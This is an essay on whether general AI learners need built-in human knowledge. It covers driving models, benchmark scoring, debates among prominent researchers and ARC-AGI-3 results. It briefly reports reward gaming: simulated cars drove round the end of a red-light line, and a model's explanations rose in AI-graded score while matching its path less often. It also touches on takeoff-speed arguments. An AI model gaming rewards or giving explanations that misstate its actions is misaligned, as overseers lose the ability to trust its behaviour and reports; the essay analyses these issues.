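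NVIDIA first rewarded its driving model for better explanations, as graded by another AI model. The average grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the share of explanations that matched the planned path fell from 62 to 53 per cent. A second reward, for matching the path, raised that share to 85 per cent. Adding a safety reward then reduced close encounters with other road users to 3.7 per cent, from 6.9 per cent before reinforcement learning, with 83 per cent of explanations matching the path. About one explanation in six still did not match, so an engineer cannot rely on the text to find out why the car acted as it did.

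It's also unclear whether reasoning in words helps while the car is driving. Training EMMA to write rationales reduced its error by 6.7 per cent, but whether the rationale came before or after the path made no significant difference. If writing the rationale helped the model choose a path, the order should matter. A more likely explanation is that learning to name the important objects improved the network during training, in which case the car could leave out the text while driving. This result may not apply to Alpamayo, whose path network takes the reasoning as an input.

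### Time and distance

Leaving out the written reasoning would save time. Alpamayo-R1 took 99 milliseconds to produce a path on a workstation graphics card, including 70 milliseconds generating about 40 words or word fragments. Without reasoning, it took 29 milliseconds. Alpamayo 2 Edge takes 160 to 190 milliseconds on a computer designed for cars, during which a car moving at 50 kilometres an hour travels 2.2 to 2.6 metres. People usually take a second or more to react to something unexpected, so this delay is acceptable in many situations, but a simple emergency braking system can respond faster. A version of EMMA built for speed, without the rationales, produced only three plans a second.

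Judging distance is a more basic weakness. EMMA cannot use lidar or radar because the models it starts from learned from ordinary pictures. It also processes at most four frames of video. In one failure, it planned to move left and did not detect a distant oncoming vehicle until the next frame. In another, it overlooked a lane merge, perhaps because the painted arrow had worn away.

Hand-supplied physics helped Alpamayo-R1 with a related problem, producing paths that a car can follow. An earlier design generated paths as a short sequence of learned codes, and only 44 per cent of them stayed within comfortable acceleration. When the model instead described paths by acceleration and turning, and generated them with flow matching, 97 per cent did. The distance between at-fault events in simulation rose from 0.59 to 1.27 kilometres. The effects of the two changes are hard to separate because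 they were made together.

### Tests that reward copying

Most recorded driving is steady, so a policy can match human drivers well by keeping its current speed, but it will then brake too late when the car in front slows. Researchers call this the copycat problem, and it helps explain how a network with no images could do well on nuScenes. To avoid this, KE:SAI first trains the network to interpret the scene, then gives it the car's speed, and finally adds three points along the intended route. It hides all three points in 75 per cent of the examples so that the policy cannot simply follow them.

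Scores can also be misleadingly high when developers generate several paths and report the one closest to the right answer, which a car on the road has no way of choosing. Fu and colleagues found that picking the best of six raised NAVSIM scores by 0.90 to 1.34 points, more than the 0.83 points separating the five best earlier models. NVIDIA's main open-loop measure for Alpamayo also uses the closest of six paths. For the small version of Alpamayo-R1, that path was off by 0.96 metres on average, compared with 2.12 metres for the path with the highest predicted probability.

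On this measure Alpamayo 2 Super improved on Alpamayo 1.5 by half a centimetre, from 0.916 to 0.911 metres. Its closed-loop score was also higher, at 1.50 against 1.37, but the margins of error overlap. NVIDIA also tested how well models explain driving decisions, and GPT-5.5, a general model, scored 0.502 against 0.433 for Alpamayo 2 Super. For this kind of knowledge, broader pretraining seems to have helped more than training on driving.

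Clean images also make driving models look better. Fu and colleagues tested ten driving models on blurred and darkened images. One model lost 7.18 points on average, and the ranking changed enough that a high score on clear images did not predict a high score on poor ones. Using a larger vision-language model barely changed the result on clear images but reduced the loss on blurred ones by 1.89 points. Pretraining may therefore be least useful when the images are clear and the roads are ordinary.

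### Supply, experience and result

| System | Supplied | Experience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMMA | Gemini, route instructions, rationales written by software | 203,117 hours of recorded driving | Average error of 0.29 m on nuScenes, but no closed-loop result |
| Alpamayo-R1 | Cosmos-Reason, 700,000 clips with explanations, equations of motion | 80,000 hours of recorded driving | Left the road in 11% of difficult simulated scenes, and drove a test car in a city |
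| Alpamayo 2 Edge | Small pretrained model, rewards | Recorded driving, then closed-loop practice in simulation | Plans a path in 160 to 190 milliseconds on a car's computer |
| Applied Intuition's model | Three teacher networks | Two million dashcam clips, then NAVSIM's examples | 85.2 on NAVSIM, or 81.4 with a tenth of the examples |
| Sorbonne and valeo.ai model | No labels or teachers for the video | 1,800 hours of online dashcam video | Competitive in simulated near-crashes |
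| KE:SAI's policy | Labelled objects and road layouts, no vision-language model | 1,800 hours of public driving data | Beat Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in closed-loop simulation |
| Waymo World Model | Genie 3, with its pretraining on general video | Waymo's camera and lidar recordings | Generates rare scenes for practice and tests, with no published measure of the benefit |

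## What designers of general learners conclude

A driving model built on Gemini can recognise a police officer the first time it drives because Gemini was trained on people's writing and photographs, which include many police officers. Researchers who want to build one learner for every task disagree about whether it should start with this kind of knowledge, and their disagreement is older than today's language models.

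### The bitter lesson and its first critic

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) drew on seventy years of AI research. In 1997 a chess computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching enormous numbers of positions. This dismayed researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. The same happened in Go twenty years later. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Computer vision researchers later replaced hand-designed features with learned ones.

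Sutton's explanation is that computation gets exponentially cheaper, but researchers work as if they will always have the same amount, because their projects end before the difference shows. Suppose built-in knowledge improves a program as much as ten times the computation would, and the price of computation halves every two years. On the same budget, a program without that knowledge will catch up in about six and a half years. A team with three years of funding is therefore better off adding the knowledge, even if the field as a whole would do better without it.

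This calculation is incomplete, because after six and a half years the program with built-in knowledge can also use ten times as much computation and should still be ahead. Sutton's argument therefore also depends on his claim that human knowledge complicates a program in ways that stop it from using extra computation well. He admits that using human knowledge and using more computation need not conflict in principle, but cites the history of AI research as evidence that they usually do. He concludes that designers should build in only methods of discovery, chiefly search and learning, and leave the system to find out about space, objects, symmetry and other agents for itself.

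A week later the roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *A Better Lesson*, replied that learning still depended on human work, which had only moved elsewhere. The networks behind Sutton's vision example look for the same patterns all over an image because people designed them that way. People also choose the training method and label the images. Brooks called not counting this work "sleight of hand". His example was a network trained for driving that misclassified a stop sign with tape on it as a 45-mile-an-hour speed-limit sign. People know that stop signs are red and speed-limit signs are white, but tens of millions of images had not taught the network to recognise a colour under changing light. Brooks also counted energy use, noting that a self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts at the time, while a human brain uses about 20.

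Later results went against Brooks's expectation that a network would need many orders of magnitude more computation to learn about images for itself. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google tested the Vision Transformer, which has very little built-in knowledge of images. Trained on 1.3 million images, it was less accurate than conventional vision networks of similar size. Pretrained on 300 million, it was more accurate, and it reached a given accuracy with two to four times less computation. But somebody had to assemble the 300 million labelled images, and Brooks wanted to count that kind of work.

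### Learning from results instead of people

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) applies the lesson to language models. David Silver led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero. He and Sutton argue that AI developers have used up most of the human data that could still improve a strong system, and that human data don't include theorems nobody has proved yet. A learner that generates its own data by acting avoids both limits, because its data improve as it does.

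Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by trial and error, using a program that checks proofs. People supplied about 0.1 per cent of the total.

They also want rewards to be based on an action's results instead of an expert's judgment beforehand. Experts who judge a cake by its recipe can reward only recipes that already look good to them, while someone who eats the cake can reward a recipe that no expert would have chosen. A tutoring program's reward could come from exam results, and a fitness program's from heart rate, sleep and daily steps. A general assistant would use a neural network to combine such signals into a reward, and the combination would be adjusted over time based on the user's satisfaction.

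Designers would then supply fewer examples but depend more on the reward, which is hard to get right. The Tartu cars, for instance, learned to drive round the end of a red-light line. Silver and Sutton expect people to notice such problems and correct the reward step by step, though they concede that this guarantees nothing. That plan is sensible for a task like baking a cake, but on a public road the first sign of a bad reward may be a crash.

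### Whether pretraining can stand in for evolution

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* allows human data at the start of learning, because AlphaProof started from human proofs. Sutton took a stricter position five months later in an interview, *Richard Sutton* (September 2025), when Patel asked him why a language model could not serve as the prior for learning by experience.

Sutton answered that a prior is a first guess about the truth, so there has to be a way to check it. A driver who expects a gap in traffic to stay open finds out a second later whether it does. In his view, a language model in conversation has no such check, because it has no goal that would make one reply better than another, and a surprising answer from the user doesn't change the model. Patel objected that models trained with rewards for correct answers had won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton called mathematics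 a different kind of problem, because working out the consequences of assumptions is computation, whereas facts about the physical world have to be learned from the world.

The exception he allowed has become large. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), its language model GPT-5.6 Sol has solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks of points and lines. A system that begins with human text can therefore go beyond what people know, at least in a field where answers can be checked exactly.

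Sutton told Patel that starting from human knowledge need not do harm but in practice always had, perhaps because researchers become attached to it. "Always" is too strong, since human data has helped in some experiments. In tests of AlphaStar, a version trained without human games scored less than a tenth as much as one trained with them, and half an hour of recorded driving made cars trained by self-play much safer around replayed traffic. But those experiments compared systems after a fixed amount of practice, and Sutton's claim is about the long run.

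He also argued that the world is too big for anyone to teach a system everything in advance. People become useful at work by learning about their particular clients and colleagues, so a general learner would have to keep learning after its release. That would be awkward in a car. Waymo gathers evidence of safety before each important software update, and that evidence would soon be out of date if the car changed how it drove every day.

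Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later ran AI at Tesla, replied within days in *Animals vs Ghosts* (Karpathy, 2025). He agrees that language models contain human choices at every stage, and that nobody has a single clean algorithm that learns everything from experience. He doubts that one exists, and the two usual proofs, AlphaZero and animals, don't convince him. Go is tiny and closed compared with the real world, and animals do not start from nothing. A newborn zebra runs after its mother within minutes, which it could not do if it began by twitching its muscles at random, as an untrained reinforcement learning policy does.

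Engineers cannot rerun evolution, so they pretrain models on internet text instead, which Karpathy calls "our crappy evolution". In Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy*, he described an attempt to do without pretraining. In OpenAI's early years, he tried to train a program to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. Random clicking almost never earned a reward, so the program had nothing to learn from. Developers now train such agents successfully by starting from a language model.

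The zebra shows that animals need a good start, but evolution produced that start by trial and error, with nobody to copy. It is therefore weak evidence that human text is the right substitute. Patel raised the related problem that evolution seems to have supplied a way of learning, while pretraining supplies knowledge. Karpathy partly agreed. He thinks pretraining gives a network both facts and the ability to solve problems, and that the facts may hold it back by making it rely too much on memory. He would like to remove most of them and keep what he calls the "cognitive core".

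According to Patel's figures, a model keeps far more information about each word of its current task than about each word of its training data. A network of 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion words or word fragments stores about 0.07 bits per word or fragment. While it works on a task, it holds about 320 kilobytes in its working memory for each new word or fragment, some 35 million times as much.

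### Built-in ideas or built-in drives

In October 2017, Marcus and LeCun debated at New York University whether AI needs more innate machinery. Marcus thought it did. The next year, alongside his criticism of AlphaZero, he published a list of that machinery, including representations of objects, places and paths, a sense of cause and effect, and operations on variables.

Marcus would build in the idea of a variable, something that can stand for any digit, and he had a simple example of why. A small network is trained to copy binary numbers, but it sees only even numbers, which all end in 0. Given 1111, people answer 1111, but the network typically answers 1110 because it has never had to produce a 1 in the last place. The training examples fit both "copy the number" and "copy all but the last digit, then write 0", so the preference for the first rule has to come from the learner.

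LeCun wanted to build in as little as would work, but his early work gives Marcus some support. In 1989 he trained several networks on just 320 small images of handwritten digits. A plain two-layer network recognised 87 per cent of new digits, and the network with the most built-in structure recognised 98.4 per cent. With so few examples, any correct built-in assumption helps a lot. LeCun later hoped that unlabelled video would make examples plentiful.

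In 2022 he set out his alternative in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. The designer supplies the layout of the system and a fixed set of drives, comparable to hunger or pain. The system learns the rest. It chooses an action as follows:

1. A perception module turns what the sensors receive into a description of the current state, s₀.
2. A world model predicts the state that would follow a possible action, s₁ = Pred(s₀, a₀), then the state after the next action, and so on.
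3. A cost module scores each predicted state. Part of the score comes from the fixed drives, and part from a learned critic that estimates how much trouble lies further ahead.
4. The system searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost, carries out the first one or two, and plans again.

Suppose a car is approaching a parked van that may hide a pedestrian, and its fixed drives assign a penalty of 100 to a collision and 0.5 to a short delay. If the world model predicts a 2 per cent risk of collision at the current speed and 0.2 per cent at a lower one, the expected penalty is 2 for keeping on and 0.7 for slowing down, so the car slows down even though nobody has written a rule about vans. But the car's behaviour in this design depends heavily on the drives, and LeCun does not let the system change them.

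V-JEPA, the video network that learned to expect hidden objects to persist, is evidence that knowledge of objects need not be built in. Its successor, V-JEPA 2, tests more of the design by using the learned model to plan actions. In 2025 Meta researchers trained it on over a million hours of video, then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It moved robot arms in laboratories where it had never trained, and picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in roughly two thirds to four fifths of attempts. That is good for so little robot experience, but well short of what a toddler can do.

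Several of these researchers have since started companies to pursue their ideas. LeCun left Meta to found Advanced Machine Intelligence, which builds world models, and Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence. Sutton cofounded Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports that he and his cofounder consider synthetic data "a big mistake".

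### Content, architecture and the speed of progress

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated a related question in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias, because they disagreed about how fast a machine might go from unimpressive to far more capable than people. Hanson thought a mind's power came mostly from its content, a huge collection of facts and skills, each useful in its place, and he admired Cyc for trying to collect them. Yudkowsky thought a good architecture mattered most, because it could find the content by itself. He pointed to chimpanzees, whose brains have much the same layout as ours and are about a third the size. Humans and chimpanzees separated only a few million years ago, yet only humans have built cities.

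How much a learning system must be given affects how much warning people would get before a machine could do most jobs. If competence at most jobs takes 10,000 separate pieces of knowledge and the leading team adds 1,000 a year, progress is visible for a decade, and other teams can buy or copy the pieces. If it instead takes ten design ideas, and a system with nine of them is nearly useless, the team that finds the tenth has a machine that can collect the 10,000 pieces as fast as its computers allow.

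AlphaGo Zero revived the argument in 2017. Yudkowsky observed that the program had discarded centuries of human knowledge about Go, the kind of content that was supposed to slow progress, and had become stronger within days. Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools that outperform people on many kinds of problems, such as methods for sorting lists, and that together these had not produced a general mind. He could therefore infer little from one more such tool about how many a general mind needs.

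Hanson's reply is fair for Go, where the rules allow unlimited practice. But Sutton pointed out to Patel that a digital learner can pass everything it has learned to its copies, while every child has to start again. Content could then spread quickly even if it were slow to gather. Silver and Sutton say that gathering it could still naturally slow self-improvement, because experiments in the physical world, such as drug trials, take time.

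In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, AI researcher Quintin Pope disputes the evidence from evolution. He argues that each generation of animals learns a great deal, then loses nearly all of it when it dies. Humans leapt ahead when culture let them pass on what they learned. AI training already stores what it learns in the network, so a new system has no comparable loss to recover. This weakens the chimpanzee argument for a jump, but it doesn't rule out a sudden improvement for some other reason, such as a much better training method.

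### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, introduces a test that compares how quickly people and machines learn something unfamiliar. The test, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small games, most of them private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys or click on a square. Nothing explains the controls or the goal. The designers left out words, numbers, familiar pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They tried to assume only a basic understanding of objects, shapes and simple physics, and of the fact that some things pursue goals.

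Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. People can solve 100 per cent of the games in that sense. The score is stricter because it depends on how few moves a player needs. Each completed level earns roughly (h/a)², where h is the number of moves a fairly good human needed and a is the number the player took. A player who takes twice as many moves as that human earns about a quarter of the marks for the level, and later levels count for more. OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48 per cent.

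At launch, the best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent. If every game had five levels, that would equal finishing the easy first level at human speed in about four of the 55 games. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9 per cent, but scores depended heavily on what the software around a model let it remember.

In the standard setup, a model receives each frame as text, with a short instruction that it is playing a game and should win. It has no tools. Its written replies carry over to the next turn, but OpenAI found that the software discarded its private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The software also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 squares, so the model could look back over at most 42 frames, but a late level in one game takes people about 50 moves. When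 OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without company-specific settings keeps the comparison fair. It has since begun publishing scores both with and without those settings. The September figures below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

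| Model and month (2026) | Standard setup | Setup that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, March | 0.50% | No score given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 7.8% | 38.3%, on the easier public games only |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The second setup gives the model a better memory but no facts about the games. People who knew some of the games could supply much more. Using software that outside researchers wrote for a few public games, Opus 4.6 improved its score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of one game but stayed at 0 on another. The foundation excludes such results from its official ranking because they partly measure the skill of the people who wrote the software.

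With the better memory, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the typical successful human on 96 per cent of levels. It learns during a game, which is hard to reconcile with Sutton's remark that language models do not change when something unexpected happens, although only its notes change, not its network. The notes also bear on Marcus's argument, because ARC Prize found that the model tracked objects, positions and rules in a compact shorthand it had made up for each game. Explicit symbols therefore seem useful for this kind of problem, but nobody had to build them in.

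The result fits Karpathy's view best, since these models began with human text and then learned unfamiliar games quickly. It is uncertain, however, how much their earlier training had prepared them. The foundation suspects that developers had trained earlier models, on purpose or not, on huge numbers of puzzles like those in its previous tests. One Gemini model used the right colour names for numbered squares although nobody had told it which number stood for which colour. The private games deliberately differ from the public ones, which makes this kind of preparation less useful but still possible.

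Brooks's question about total cost also applies to GPT-6 Astra, which needed less experience than people but much more money. Its 62.7 per cent cost $26,098, or about $475 a game, while human testers received about $13 for each game they tried, plus bonuses.

The scoring exaggerates the rise from 0.5 to 99.9 per cent in six months, which looks like the sudden progress that Yudkowsky expects. The foundation stops a model that uses more than five times the human number of moves on a level. A model just inside that limit earns 4 per cent for the level, and one that uses three times the human number earns 11 per cent. As a model's efficiency steadily improves, its score therefore stays near zero and then climbs steeply, and the change of memory setup made the climb steeper.

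### What each position predicts

Sutton told Patel that his lesson describes seventy years of research and need not hold for the next seventy. The positions still lead to different forecasts.

| Position | What it predicts that the others do not | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Sutton | Systems that learn only from their own experience will overtake those that began with human text | Systems that began with text keep improving through experience and stay ahead |
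| Silver and Sutton | Even a system that begins with human examples will get most of its later ability from data it generates itself | Progress stalls wherever nobody can measure results well enough to reward them |
| Brooks | Each new kind of task will keep demanding a lot of human design, data and energy | One unchanged system learns many new tasks cheaply |
| Karpathy | A model stripped of most memorised facts will cope better with unfamiliar problems | Removing the facts makes it worse at them |
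| Marcus | Networks with built-in objects, variables and causes will generalise further from less data | Plain networks generalise as far from the same data |
| LeCun | Learning to predict video in abstract form will give physical skills that learning from text cannot | Language models match such systems at handling real objects |
| Hanson | Ability will arrive piece by piece, spread across many teams | One team's new design pulls far ahead in many fields at once |
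| Yudkowsky | A single improvement in design could raise ability in many fields within days or months | General learners keep improving slowly, one field at a time |
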